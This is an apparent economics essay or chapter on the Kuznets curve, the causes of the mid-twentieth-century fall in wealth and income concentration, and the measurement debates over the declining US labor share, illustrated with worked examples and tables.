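The annual share of the top 1% fell from a peak of 15.4% in 1916 to 8.5% in 1948. About half of that fall came after 1939, when the share was still 11.9%. The share of the top 5% had not fallen by 1939, because the groups just below the top 1% had gained what the top 1% lost.

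Kuznets and Jenks also checked whether top income shares had fallen merely because the rich left more of their income inside companies. They assigned undistributed corporate profits to the top groups in proportion to their dividends. With this correction, the after-tax share of the top 5% still fell by well over a third between 1939 and 1944. Piketty and Saez (2007) rebuilt the series from tax returns for 1913 to 2002. They judged that Kuznets had tended to underestimate the level of top shares, but his finding of a large fall has held up.

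### The migration model

In *Economic Growth and Income Inequality*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Kuznets (1955) treated this fall as a puzzle because two forces should have made incomes more unequal. One was saving. The top 5% of Americans did almost two thirds of all personal saving, so, other things being equal, they should have come to own a growing share of the country's assets. This is close to the concentration mechanism in Marx and Piketty, but Kuznets thought that taxes and inflation, smaller families among the rich, and new industries that reduced the relative importance of old fortunes had offset it. He also said that his argument could not determine whether these offsetting forces would outweigh the effect of saving.

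The other force was the movement of people from farms to cities, where incomes were higher and more unequal. A simplified version of his model shows why migration can first widen and then narrow inequality. Let every farmer earn 1 and every city worker earn 2, and let a share p of the population live in cities. Total income per head is then 1 + p, and city workers receive 2p/(1 + p) of it. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 1, when one person has everything. With only two income levels, it equals the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population:

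Gini = 2p/(1 + p) − p = p(1 − p)/(1 + p)

When 10% of people live in cities, the Gini is 0.08. It peaks at 0.17 when about 41% live in cities and falls to 0.05 when 90% do. Nobody becomes poorer, and every migrant's income doubles. Inequality rises at first because migration creates a high-income minority, and it falls later because the remaining farmers become a small minority. A wider income gap between city and farm makes the peak earlier and higher. If city workers earn 4, the Gini peaks at 0.33 when a third of the population has moved.

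Kuznets's own illustration is less reassuring, because he allowed for inequality within each sector. In the case he considered more realistic, city incomes average twice farm incomes and are more unequal. As the farm population falls from 80% to 50% of the total, the gap between the income shares of the richest and poorest fifths widens from 28.3 to 36.0 points. When the farm population reaches 20%, the gap has narrowed only to 33.8 points. The poorest fifth's share of income falls throughout, from 9.3% to 4.9%.

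Migration alone therefore could not explain the narrowing that Kuznets had observed. He concluded that the poorer groups within cities must have raised their share of income. He suggested that people born in cities were better able to organize and to use the opportunities there than new arrivals were, and that their growing political power had led to protective legislation. Many later accounts attribute the downward half of the curve to migration alone, but Kuznets relied on these changes in the position of the urban poor. (Much of the fall in his American data also came with war and higher taxes.)

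### From conjecture to forecast

This argument led Kuznets to propose that inequality widens early in industrialization, stabilizes and then narrows. His evidence for the narrowing came from the United States, Britain and parts of Germany. In Britain, the income share of the top 5% fell from 46% in 1880 to 24% in 1947. He had almost no evidence for the earlier widening. In a footnote, he cited Prussian figures in which the share of the top 5% rose from 21% in 1854 to 25% in 1875, but said he could not judge their reliability. He described the paper as perhaps 5% empirical information and "95 per cent speculation", and admitted that wishful thinking might have influenced some of it.

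Kuznets was just as careful about poor countries. He had only one income distribution each for India, Ceylon and Puerto Rico, so he could not identify a trend. He asked whether poor countries would repeat the pattern of the rich ones and warned against simple analogies, partly because he doubted that their political systems could withstand even wider inequality.

Much of this caution disappeared as other economists turned the conjecture into the "Kuznets curve", an inverted U that countries were supposed to follow as they grew richer. In his 2013 book, Piketty attributes some of the curve's appeal to the Cold War, when it gave poor countries a reason to stay capitalist and wait for inequality to fall. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, now lists the inverted U among Kuznets's "discoveries". Hodder Education Magazines' *Inequality in less-developed countries*,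 written for school students, says he "found" that inequality rises in poor countries as they grow.

Early statistical tests seemed to justify this confidence. In 1976 Montek Ahluwalia of the World Bank compared 60 countries and found that inequality was highest in middle-income countries. But comparing countries at about the same time can show how inequality changes as a country develops only if poor countries will later resemble the middle-income ones. Many middle-income countries were in Latin America, where landownership had been very unequal since colonial times. They could produce the hump in the data even if no country's inequality ever rose and then fell. Sudhir Anand and Ravi Kanbur showed in 1993 that the shape of Ahluwalia's curve also depended on the choice of data and formula.

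A better test follows each country over time. In 1996 Klaus Deininger and Lyn Squire, also at the World Bank, assembled a large collection of household surveys that made this possible for many countries. In 1998 they reported that the data gave little support to Kuznets's hypothesis, since most countries with enough surveys showed no inverted U. In 2000 Robert Barro found that the curve was a clear regularity in a panel of countries but explained little of the variation in inequality, either between countries or over time. His results suggest that a country's income level may influence its inequality but is a poor basis for forecasting it.

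Later evidence from rich countries was more damaging to the forecast. By 1980 fewer than one in twenty American workers worked on a farm, so the United States should have been far past the curve's peak. With 97% of people outside farming, the two-income model gives a Gini of 0.015, and further migration out of farming could only lower it. Yet the Census Bureau's Gini for American household income rose from about 0.40 in 1980 to almost 0.49 in the early 2020s, although a change of survey method in 1993 accounts for part of the increase. In Britain the Gini for disposable income rose from about 0.25 in 1979 to about 0.34 in 1990. Inequality rose much less in some other rich countries, but the forecast gave no reason to expect a large rise in any rich country.

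### Kuznets waves

One defense of Kuznets is that a new shift between sectors has restarted the process. Piketty and Saez raise, but do not adopt, the possibility that a new industrial revolution has increased inequality since the 1970s and that inequality will fall again as more workers benefit from the innovations. The arithmetic of the two-income model is the same if the sector paying 1 is routine manufacturing and services and the sector paying 2 is work with advanced technology, so inequality would rise until about two fifths of workers had moved.

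In his 2016 book *Global Inequality*, Branko Milanovic, a former World Bank economist, replaced the single Kuznets curve with repeated "Kuznets waves". In his account, inequality in the rich countries rose during industrialization, fell for much of the twentieth century and began rising again around 1980. He attributes the second rise to information technology, the shift of work from manufacturing to services, globalization and policies that favored the rich. He also says politics and war played a large part in the downswings, so his waves are less automatic than the textbook curve.

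Waves fit the history better than a single curve, but they are harder to refute. Any rise in inequality can be called an upswing and any fall a downswing, so the theory predicts little until someone says in advance when the turn will come. Economists could use the sectoral version to date the turn if they agreed on which sector is new and how many workers have entered it. Milanovic lists forces that might reduce inequality, including higher taxes, more education and the erosion of early innovators' profits, but he does not say when they will prevail, a weakness his account shares with Marx's tendencies.

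Kuznets thought that much of Marxian economics might be an overgeneralization from England in the first half of the nineteenth century, when inequality may have widened. He gave the same warning about his own paper, whose evidence came mostly from decades of falling inequality. Someone who relied on his curve in 1955 would have been right about American incomes for roughly 25 years and, on most measures, wrong for the 45 years since. Someone who expected growing concentration would have had the opposite record. The mid-century data counted against the capital-concentration thesis, but the forecast that replaced it also failed, so a fair test has to compare the two forecasts.

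## Why inequality fell between 1914 and 1980

Economists disagree about why wealth and top incomes became less concentrated in these decades. Some attribute the decline to wars and the policies that followed them, which could have interrupted a tendency for capital to concentrate without ending it. Others argue that ordinary growth allowed most families to acquire assets, in which case the mid-century data are evidence against such a tendency.

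### How far wealth shares and β fell

In Europe, top wealth shares fell proportionally more than the American top income shares that Kuznets measured. In the table, the French and British shares and the American share for 1979 are Piketty's, as given in *Resurgence of Capital or rise of the Working Rich?* (2015). His book gives the American share in 1910 as about 45%. The original estimates of β come from Piketty and Zucman's *Capital is Back* (2013). The Swedish figures and the revised British β come from Waldenström's *Wealth and History* (2021), which reviews newer data.

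| | Top 1% share of wealth, about 1910 | Top 1% share of wealth, 1970s | β before 1914, original estimate | β before 1914, newer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 60% | 22% | 600–700% | none |
| Britain | 70% | 23% | 700% | 450% |
| Sweden | 50% or more | about 20% | none | 450–500% |
| United States | about 45% | 28% | 400–500% | none |

By 1970, private wealth in the largest rich economies had fallen to 200% to 300% of national income. The decline was smaller in the United States, where wealth including public assets was still 404% of income in 1970.

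If the economist Jakob Madsen's revision of the British series is right, much of the British fall in β never happened. Madsen found that the original series included the wealth of southern Ireland but not its income, and counted some farm income and capital gains as business profit. The series also switches to a different source in 1920, and it shows wealth falling by more than three years of national income between 1913 and 1920. Madsen's correction does not affect the fall in the top 1% share, and even Waldenström accepts that the wars had a larger and more lasting effect on β in France and Germany.

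### Destruction, saving and asset prices

Piketty and Zucman attribute the fall in national wealth relative to income between 1910 and 1950 to physical destruction, low saving and falling asset prices. Destruction accounts for about a quarter of the fall in France and Germany but only 4% in Britain. Low saving accounts for a little over a third in France and Germany and 46% in Britain. Falling asset prices account for the rest, and mattered more in Britain than in France or Germany.

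Low saving reduces β even if no wealth is lost, because income grows faster than wealth. If a country with a β of 7 saves nothing for 40 years while its income grows by 1% a year, its β falls to 4.7. During the wars, government deficits absorbed much of what families saved, and Britain and France sold foreign investments to pay for imports. They lost others through default and expropriation, as when the Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's bonds in 1918. In 1910, net foreign assets were worth almost two years of national income in Britain and more than one in France. By 1950, they were close to zero in both countries.

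British asset prices also fell 1.9% a year relative to consumer prices between 1910 and 1950, losing more than half their real value. Piketty and Zucman attribute much of the fall in European asset prices to policies that reduced what owners could earn, such as rent control. If a government freezes a building's rent while other prices double, the rent buys half as much, and a buyer who wants the same return will pay only half as much in real terms. Nationalization moved coal mines, railways and banks from private to public ownership. By the 1950s, the net wealth of European governments equaled about a year's national income.

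Piketty and Zucman calculate the price effect as a residual, the change in wealth that the other two parts leave unexplained. If their estimate of 1910 wealth is too high, the excess would appear in their results as a capital loss. Madsen's corrections would shrink the price effect more than the other two parts of the British decomposition.

### What inflation did to a bond fortune

According to Piketty's book, French inflation averaged more than 13% a year from 1913 to 1950, enough to multiply prices by about 100. Suppose a family owned 1 million francs of government bonds in 1913, paying 3% a year. If it spent the interest, it still had 1 million francs in 1950, but they bought only what 10,000 francs had bought in 1913. If it lived on other income and reinvested all the interest at 3%, it had about 3 million francs, worth 30,000 in 1913 money, a loss of 97%. A family with the same amount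 in farmland would have lost nothing to inflation as long as land prices kept up with other prices.

Inflation reduced the real value of government bonds and, in the same proportion, the government's debt. It therefore reduced private wealth but not national wealth, and it plays no part in the decomposition above. Differences in inflation help explain why private wealth fell less in Britain than in France and Germany while national wealth fell more. Britain had much lower inflation, so its investors still held a large amount of public debt in 1950. The effect on top shares depends on who held the bonds, and many people with modest savings held them too.

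### Taxes and the failure of fortunes to recover

These shocks were mostly over by 1950, yet top wealth shares kept falling for another quarter century. Piketty attributes this to progressive taxes and fast growth, which kept large fortunes from rebuilding. Without taxes, a fortune that earns 5% can keep pace with 4% growth if its owners reinvest most of the return. But if taxes take 60% of the return, leaving 2%, the fortune falls behind even if its owners spend nothing, and it halves relative to the economy in about 36 years. A 50% inheritance tax once every 30 years is equivalent to losing a further 2.3% a year.

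Legal rates were even higher than in this example. The top American income tax rate was 91% for most of the 1950s, and the top estate tax rate was 77% from 1941 to 1976. Few rich people paid 91% on most of their income, because the tax on capital gains was at most 25% and owners could leave profits inside companies.

In a survey of long-run data, Jesper Roine and Waldenström find that high marginal tax rates and democracy are associated with lower top shares, and that top shares tend to rise in periods of above-average growth. These are correlations, but the second is hard to reconcile with the view, shared by Piketty and his critics, that growth reduces inequality.

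### Scheidel's stronger claim

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that throughout recorded history only mass-mobilization war, violent revolution, state collapse and lethal epidemics have substantially reduced inequality. His clearest modern example is Japan, where the top 1%'s share of income fell from 19.9% in 1938 to 6.4% in 1945.

Scheidel treats the high taxes, strong unions and welfare states of the postwar decades largely as products of the world wars. Evidence that taxes reduced inequality can therefore count against his view only if it comes from a place the wars did not affect. According to J. Bradford DeLong, writing for Project Syndicate, Piketty's book similarly portrays the forces of concentration as so strong that only world wars and revolutions can counter them, and only temporarily. DeLong adds that Piketty does not act as if concentration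 were unavoidable.

### Neutral countries

Sweden fought in neither world war but became about as equal as the countries that fought. Bengtsson, Molinder and Prado (2026), in *Income Inequality and Structural Transformation*, reconstructed Swedish incomes from about 232,000 individual tax returns and other records. They found that the top 10% received 48% of all income in 1900 and 37% in 1950.

Swedish farming was severely unequal, with landlords at one end and hired laborers and unpaid relatives at the other, whereas Kuznets had assumed that incomes were more equal in farming than in industry. Farm laborers declined from more than a fifth of the workforce in 1890 to less than a tenth in 1940, and unpaid family workers from about a fifth in 1910 to 5%. As people moved into better-paid factory and office jobs, the middle of the distribution gained most. Capital income's share of national income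 also fell after 1920, which reduced inequality further. Schooling and progressive taxes contributed mainly after 1950, too late to explain the earlier fall. Bengtsson and colleagues describe their method as accounting, not a test of causes. It shows which low-paid jobs disappeared, but not whether they would have disappeared as fast without the wars.

Sweden is strong evidence that inequality can fall without bombing or invasion, but weaker evidence that other shocks didn't matter. Destruction accounted for only 4% of the British fall in β, so a country that escaped it could still have experienced most of what lowered β in Britain. Sweden also had high inflation during the First World War, and in 1932 the collapse of the financier Ivar Kreuger's companies ruined many wealthy investors. Waldenström cites Spain as another neutral country whose top wealth shares fell, but Spain had a civil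 war from 1936 to 1939.

Switzerland was neutral and kept taxes low. Fabien Dell, Piketty and Emmanuel Saez reported in 2007 that wealth concentration fell much less there than in other rich countries, as one would expect if taxes and shocks were decisive. But fewer than a third of Swiss households owned their homes in 1970, so Switzerland also fits the view that equality came from widespread homeownership.

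### Unions, schooling and American incomes

Two other explanations concern wages, and the first is unions. In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu assembled American opinion polls and other surveys with about 980,000 respondents, going back to 1936. Union households consistently earned roughly 10% to 20% more than comparable households. When membership peaked at mid-century, they were also less educated and less often white than other households, so the extra pay went largely to people who would otherwise have earned little. To separate the effect of unions from other changes, the economists used the legalization of unions in 1935 and the wartime War Labor Board's support for organizing. They concluded that unions explain a significant share of the fall in income inequality between the mid-1930s and the late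 1940s. Since part of their evidence rests on the actions of a wartime agency, this explanation is only partly separate from the effects of war.

Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz emphasize schooling in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). About 9% of young Americans finished high school in 1910 and about half did by 1940. The supply of educated workers grew faster than employers' demand for them, which reduced the extra pay that education brought. Higher wages for ordinary workers could help them save, but the spread of schooling does little to directly explain what happened to the fortunes of the richest 1%.

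Top income shares in the United States may also have fallen less than most accounts assume. Geloso, Magness and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Pronounced is the U-Curve?* that Piketty and Saez overstated inequality before 1960 and exaggerated its decline during the Second World War, and that the Great Depression mattered more. For the years when few Americans filed tax returns, Piketty and Saez estimated the missing returns from the ratio of married to single filers in 1942, when many men were in the armed forces. Geloso and Toda (2024) report in *Pareto's Limits* that a larger sample from 1941 gives corrections about half as large.

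Geloso and Toda also object to how researchers estimated top incomes for years before 1966. With only tables of taxpayers by income bracket, researchers located the richest 1% by assuming that high incomes follow a Pareto distribution. A method without this assumption gives results closer to those from the individual records available for later years. Applied to the earlier tables, it raises estimated inequality from the 1940s to the 1960s and hardly changes the 1920s and 1930s, so the mid-century low is shallower. Bengtsson and colleagues maintain that even under the revisionists' assumptions, inequality was high in the early 1900s and fell drastically after 1920.

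If the Depression reduced inequality more than the war did, that is stronger evidence against Scheidel's theory than against Piketty's. Scheidel attributes the fall to mass violence, while Piketty counts the crash of 1929 among the shocks that caused it.

### Homes and pensions

Waldenström (2025) argues instead that inequality fell because most people became owners. His *Position Paper on Wealth inequality and inheritance taxation* summarizes this argument from his book *Richer and More Equal*. Around 1900, most wealth consisted of farmland and businesses owned by a small upper class, and only 20% to 30% of households owned their homes. By the late twentieth century, the share of homeowners was often 50% to 70%. Democracy, schooling, better labor rights and mortgage lending let workers save. Houses and funded pensions have grown from about a quarter of private wealth in 1950 to about three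 quarters. He finds that top shares fell between 1910 and 1980 because the wealth of the bottom 90% grew, not because the wealth of the top 1% declined.

This finding does not establish the cause, because an explanation has to cover both why ordinary families gained and why the rich did not keep up. Suppose the richest 1% own 60 units of wealth and everyone else owns 40. If everyone else's wealth grows sixfold to 240 and the rich still own 60, the top share falls to 20%. If the fortunes of the rich also grow sixfold, the top share stays at 60%.

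The Independent Institute's review of *Richer and More Equal* gives figures for the century from 1910 to 2010. In France, the wealth of the top 1% grew 3-fold and that of the bottom 90% grew 24-fold. In the United States, the increases were 16-fold and 26-fold. Since the wealth of the bottom 90% grew by similar amounts in both countries, inequality fell more in France mainly because its largest fortunes grew so little. In Britain, the top 1% gained almost nothing, although the economy grew several times over. These figures include the decades after 1980, when American fortunes grew quickly, but they are still consistent with a large effect from whatever held back the rich in Europe.

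The timing also limits Waldenström's explanation. Until about 1950, the share of the top 10% was fairly stable in the countries with data, so the share lost by the richest 1% went mostly to the rest of the top 10%. Homeownership spread more widely mainly after that. Shocks therefore seem more important in the first half of the period, and popular ownership in the second. Waldenström accepts that taxes restrained large fortunes but argues that postwar taxes on wages also made it harder for ordinary families to save, which makes the overall effect of taxation on wealth inequality ambiguous.

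Counting rights to public pensions as wealth would make the fall in inequality even larger. In recent Swedish data, doing so cuts the top 1%'s share of wealth from about 20% to about 10%. But nobody can sell a state pension or use it to control a company, so it matters little to a thesis about who owns capital.

### Could anyone have predicted the interruption?

Marx's six counteracting influences do not include war, inflation or progressive taxation, so anyone who uses these to explain why wealth did not concentrate after 1914 is adding exceptions to his theory after the event. Piketty also built his theory knowing what had happened over the whole century. He and Zucman attribute the low β of the mid-twentieth century to "special circumstances", an explanation that is easier to give in hindsight.

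Some evidence for the thesis predates the shocks, though. In 1881 the French economist Paul Leroy-Beaulieu argued that inequality was falling and would keep falling. But over the next thirty-odd years, while France had low taxes, stable prices and no major European war, wealth became more concentrated. In Piketty's series, the top 1% share of wealth rose from 45–50% at the start of the nineteenth century to about 60% on the eve of the First World War. A supporter of the thesis could have predicted in 1881 that wealth would become more concentrated, without knowing about any later shock.

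A conditional version of the thesis, that ownership concentrates or stays concentrated wherever capital escapes destruction, high inflation and heavy taxation, can also be tested. A country that met these conditions and still became much more equal would refute it. Switzerland nearly met them, and inequality there fell relatively little. Sweden before 1950 is the hardest case for this version to explain, because incomes became more equal before progressive taxes had much effect. But Sweden did not fully meet the conditions, because it went through the Kreuger crash and wartime inflation. If this version is right, concentration should also return where governments lift the restraints on capital. Since 1980 it has returned in the United States, according to most estimates, but hardly at all in much of Europe.

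Anyone who calls this period an "interruption" also assumes that the restraints came from outside the economy. Unions and workers' parties grew out of industrial capitalism, as Marx expected, but in much of western Europe workers voted for taxes, pensions and housing policy instead of expropriating the owners. If concentration regularly provokes a political response that reverses it, the thesis should predict alternating periods of concentration and equalization. Scheidel would answer that voters won these policies only because of the wars. The few neutral countries differ in too many other ways to show whether he is right.

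## How far the labor share has fallen

The first of the seven claims is that the labor share will fall. In the most widely cited American series, it fell from about 65% of nonfarm business output in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. But part of this 12-point drop comes from how statisticians divide income between labor and capital, and economists disagree about how large that part is.

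### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics computes its series

The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the compensation of everyone who works in the business sector by the sector's gross output. The bureau's *Estimating the U.S. labor share* (2017), by Michael Giandrea and Shawn Sprague, explains why the measure leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households. Statisticians measure their output largely by what they pay their workers, which pushes their labor share toward 100%.

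Employee pay is the larger and more reliable part of compensation, because it comes mainly from payroll records. No record separates what the self-employed earn by working from the return on their own capital. The bureau assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees, so

labor share = (employee pay / output) × (1 + self-employed hours / employee hours)

If employee pay is 55% of output and the self-employed work 9 hours for every 91 that employees work, the labor share is 60.4%.

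Giandrea and Sprague report that the share fell by only about 2 points between 1947 and the turn of the century. It then dropped below 60% for the first time in 2005, reached 56.0% at the end of 2011 and recovered to 58.4% by the third quarter of 2016. Later revisions seem to have lowered these levels. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the same series as an index, with 2017 set to 100 and the third quarter of 2026 at 93.7. If the latest figure is 53.0%, the 2017 average was about 56.5%, almost two points below the 58.4% the bureau had published for late 2016. Comparing figures published in different years is therefore unreliable.

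### Four record lows

Revisions also affect the newest figures. The bureau announced that its first estimate for each of the last four quarters was the lowest since 1947. The last column of the table converts the November index into percentages.

| Quarter | First estimate | Next estimate found in later reports | November 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% (March) | 54.4% (May) | 54.1% |
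| First quarter of 2026 | 54.1% (May) | 53.7% (June) | 54.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.9% (August) | 52.8% (September) | 53.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% (November) | none | 53.0% |

The March figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Sethi (2026), in *Productivity*, and Quartz (2026) reported the revisions of May and June. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the second quarter at 52.9%, and in September it lowered this to 52.8%. In November it called 53.0% the lowest figure on record, even though both earlier second-quarter estimates were lower, because it had since raised its estimate for that quarter. The annual update of the national accounts had changed the data back to 2021. For the second quarter, the Bureau raised the growth of hourly pay from an annual rate of 2.6% to 4.0%, and the growth of output from 1.7% to 2.4%.

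In the November data, the labor share was already 53.9% in the third quarter of 2025, so neither of the next two quarters was a record low after all. A half-point revision is large compared with the 0.9-point fall over the past year, but small compared with the fall since the 1950s.

A broader series divides employee pay by gross domestic income, which is all income earned in the country, including income from government, farming and housing. *Labor share research*, an analysis of national accounts data, finds that this ratio fell from 58.4% in 1970 to 51.9% in 2024. The ratio requires no assumption about how to divide self-employment income between labor and capital, but it counts none of that income as labor's, so it rises when a shopkeeper closes the shop and takes a job. Starting in 1970 makes the decline look larger, because the ratio was then close to its postwar peak.

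### One economy with three labor shares

Suppose that an economy's output is 100. Employees receive 55, the self-employed receive 10, and depreciation is 16.

- Counting employees only, the labor share is 55%.
- Counting two thirds of self-employed income as pay for work, it is 61.7%.
- Dividing the same labor income by net output, which is 84, gives 73%.

Everyone's income is the same in all three calculations. Such differences in method explain why the Tax Foundation, an American tax-policy group, puts capital's share at no more than 31.7% of net income while the bureau's series seems to leave 47% for capital.

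A correction to the labor share changes its trend, and not just its level, only if the item it corrects has grown or shrunk relative to output. Suppose that in an earlier year labor income was 65 and depreciation was 13, out of a gross output of 100. The gross labor share would then have fallen 3.3 points, from 65% to 61.7%, and the net share 1.3 points, from 74.7% to 73.4%. The net share would have fallen less because depreciation grew relative to output.

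### The self-employed

In 2002 Douglas Gollin showed that many poor countries seemed to have very low labor shares only because economists had treated all self-employed income as capital income. He proposed counting all of it as labor income, dividing it between labor and capital in the same proportion as income in the rest of the economy, or assuming the self-employed earn the average employee's wage for their labor. Gollin compared the level of the labor share across countries, but the same choices also affect its measured trend in the United States.

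Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, compared several methods for the nonfarm business sector.

| Treatment of the self-employed | Average, 1948–1987 | Average, 2010–2012 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hourly pay as employees (the bureau's method) | 64.6% | 58.3% | −6.4 |
| Same labor share as the rest of the economy | 62.7% | 58.1% | −4.7 |
| Same return on capital as other businesses | 62.9% | 59.3% | −3.6 |
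| Left out of labor income | 57.1% | 53.3% | −3.9 |

They conclude that the bureau's method creates about a third of the decline. In 1987 it credited the self-employed with labor income equal to 121% of everything they earned, which implies that their shops and tools lost money. By 2012 it credited them with only 55%. The self-employed worked a shrinking share of all hours, but their income held up because those at the top earned much more. The richest 1% of taxpayers received 26% of self-employed income in 1948 and 55% in 2010. The Tax Foundation adds that self-employed income has been a fairly stable share of total income since the late 1980s, so splitting it between labor and capital in fixed proportions could not produce a trend, but changing the proportions over time can.

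Roc Armenter, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, estimated that the effect accounts for between a third and a half of the decline, according to a summary by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2016). He found that the rest was real and came after about 2000.

Comparing the self-employed with more similar employees does not remove more of the decline. Giandrea and Jay Stewart assigned them the hourly pay of corporate employees in the same occupation, which raised the labor share by about half a point in 1979 and by almost nothing in 2013, making the decline slightly larger. An OECD paper, *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, matches them with employees by sex, age, industry and education, and finds an American labor share 2.5 points higher. Both methods still value an hour of self-employment at an employee's wage, an assumption that Elsby and colleagues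 question. Mullin (2019), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, notes that there is no particular reason to think any method of dividing self-employment income is accurate.

### Depreciation and housing

Depreciation rose from 12.8% of gross domestic income in 1970 to 16.5% in 2024, partly because businesses now own more computers and software, which lose value quickly. After subtracting depreciation from income, employees' share fell from 67.0% to 62.2%. That is a drop of 4.8 percentage points instead of 6.5, so the adjustment removes about a quarter of the decline. Bunker reports in *Is labour's share of income really declining?* that Benjamin Bridgman of the Bureau of Economic Analysis also found that accounting for depreciation reduces the decline but doesn't eliminate it.

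In *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy group, calculates that workers received 68.5% of nonfarm businesses' net income in 1948 and 68.8% in 2014. But in the same series, the share came close to 75% during the technology boom of the late 1990s, then fell about 6 points by 2014.

In *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Karabarbounis argues for using gross shares. He says that net output is less accurate because statisticians have to estimate depreciation, and that gross output is better for studying production. But the capital-concentration thesis is about what owners receive, and they cannot spend the part of gross income that replaces worn-out machines. Net shares are therefore a better test of the thesis, despite their larger errors.

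Housing affects the net share most. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves and count the estimated rent as income. Producing this income takes almost no paid labor, so nearly all of it goes to capital. In 2015 Matthew Rognlie divided the net capital income of the large rich economies between housing and everything else. He found that housing accounted for the entire increase in capital's net share since 1948. Outside housing, capital's share had fallen for several decades and then recovered, with little overall change. Bunker notes that Piketty and Zucman, by contrast, find a rising American capital share even without housing. The starting date may explain much of this disagreement, since the recovery appears as an overall rise only if the comparison starts at the low point of the 1970s.

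Rognlie's finding weakens Piketty's account of the whole postwar period, but it explains little of the bureau's series, which already excludes owner-occupied homes. It also explains little of the recent decline, because in Karabarbounis's data the gross labor share of the whole economy fell by 1.8 percentage points per decade between 1996 and 2022 with housing included, and by 2.0 without it.

### Software and research as investment

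Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng made the most far-reaching correction in 2020. American statisticians once treated business spending on software and research as a running cost, like electricity. They began counting software as investment in 1999, and research and artistic works in 2013.

Suppose a firm pays 60 in wages and its output is 100 when its software counts as a running cost. If statisticians now count the 5 it spends on software as investment, output becomes 105. Wages are still 60, so the extra 5 appears as capital income and the labor share is 57.1% instead of 60%. If the firm's annual software spending had grown from 1 to 5, its labor share would have fallen from 59.4% to 57.1% under the new rule but stayed at 60% under the old one.

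Koh and his coauthors find that the new accounting treatment accounts for the entire decline in the American labor share, and that there is no downward trend under the old rules. But Elsby and colleagues report that the 2013 revision had little effect on the trend. The two findings are compatible because software already counted as investment before 2013, and the revision also raised measured employee pay by changing how the accounts treat pensions.

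The old rules are not necessarily right, however. Karabarbounis defends the new treatment because software and research bring their owners income in later years, as machines do. He argues that if an economy produces 100, pays 60 in wages and invests 20, measuring labor's share as 60 out of the remaining 80, or 75%, ignores wealth that the owners have gained. Robert Barro has objected that national accounts count each investment twice, once when a firm makes it and again when it yields income. Koh and his coauthors also question whether all the additional income belongs to capital, since the employees who write the software may receive part of it.

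Karabarbounis thinks the result from Koh and his coauthors identifies the kind of capital whose income grew, but does not show that labor's share stayed constant. Much of this capital wears out quickly, however, so a net measure already removes much of the effect that Koh and his coauthors describe. If 4 of the 5 spent on software only replaces older programs, the new rule raises net output from 100 to 101, ignoring other depreciation, and labor's net share is 59.4%.

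### Owners' profits and pay in shares

The problem of the self-employed also affects corporations. An owner who works for his own company receives a salary from it, but taxes influence how much of his income he takes as salary and how much as profit. Many American companies are pass-through businesses, whose owners pay tax on the profit through their personal returns. In the S corporation, the most common incorporated form of pass-through business, owners save payroll tax by taking income as profit instead of salary. In an ordinary corporation, a salary often saves tax because the company can deduct it from its taxable profit.

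Suppose a medical practice adds $3 million in value a year. It pays its staff $2 million and its owner, who is also its main doctor, a salary of $900,000, which leaves $100,000 in profit. The labor share is 97%. The owner then turns the practice into an S corporation and takes $300,000 as salary and $700,000 as profit. The labor share falls to 77%, although the doctor does the same work for the same total income.

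Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated in 2022 that the growth of pass-through businesses explains about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017. They had earlier found that a pass-through firm's profit typically drops by about three quarters after its owner retires or dies early, which suggests that most of the profit came from the owner's work and skill. Some of the drop may instead come from the disruption of losing an owner, so their estimate could be too high.

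Pay in shares causes a similar problem in large companies. The national accounts count a stock option as pay when the employee exercises it and owes ordinary income tax on the gain. They omit options that qualify for capital gains treatment. Karabarbounis cites research by Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan that puts these at between a third and a half of the total. The three economists instead count the value of shares and options when companies grant them. They estimate that this removes roughly a third or more of the labor share's decline since the 1980s.

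Stock options also distort the timing of the decline. Elsby and colleagues trace about half of the rise and fall in employees' share between 1998 and 2003 to a few industries in technology and investment banking, where many employees exercised options during the boom. Measuring the decline from the share's 2001 peak therefore exaggerates it.

Fatih Guvenen and colleagues found that American multinationals record profits in low-tax countries by transferring patents and other intangible assets to foreign subsidiaries. Counting these profits as US income makes the fall in the labor share between 1987 and 2008 almost one percentage point larger.

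### What remains of the decline

Together these estimates would turn the fall into a rise, but they cannot simply be added, because they apply to different series and periods and some of them overlap. The adjustment for the self-employed applies to the bureau's series and not to the corporate labor share, while the estimate for pass-through businesses applies to corporations. Subtracting depreciation and treating software as a running cost remove much of the same income. Subtracting depreciation also raises housing's share of income, because buildings wear out slowly. Relabeled profit and pay in shares overlap less, because the first mainly concerns owners of private firms and the second mainly employees of large companies.

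Karabarbounis's figures show when the gross labor share fell. The table gives the changes in percentage points per decade, and its first row assumes that the self-employed have the same labor share as everyone else.

| | 1946–1970 | 1971–1995 | 1996–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | −0.2 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Without housing | 0.3 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Without government | −1.3 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Corporations only | −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.3 |

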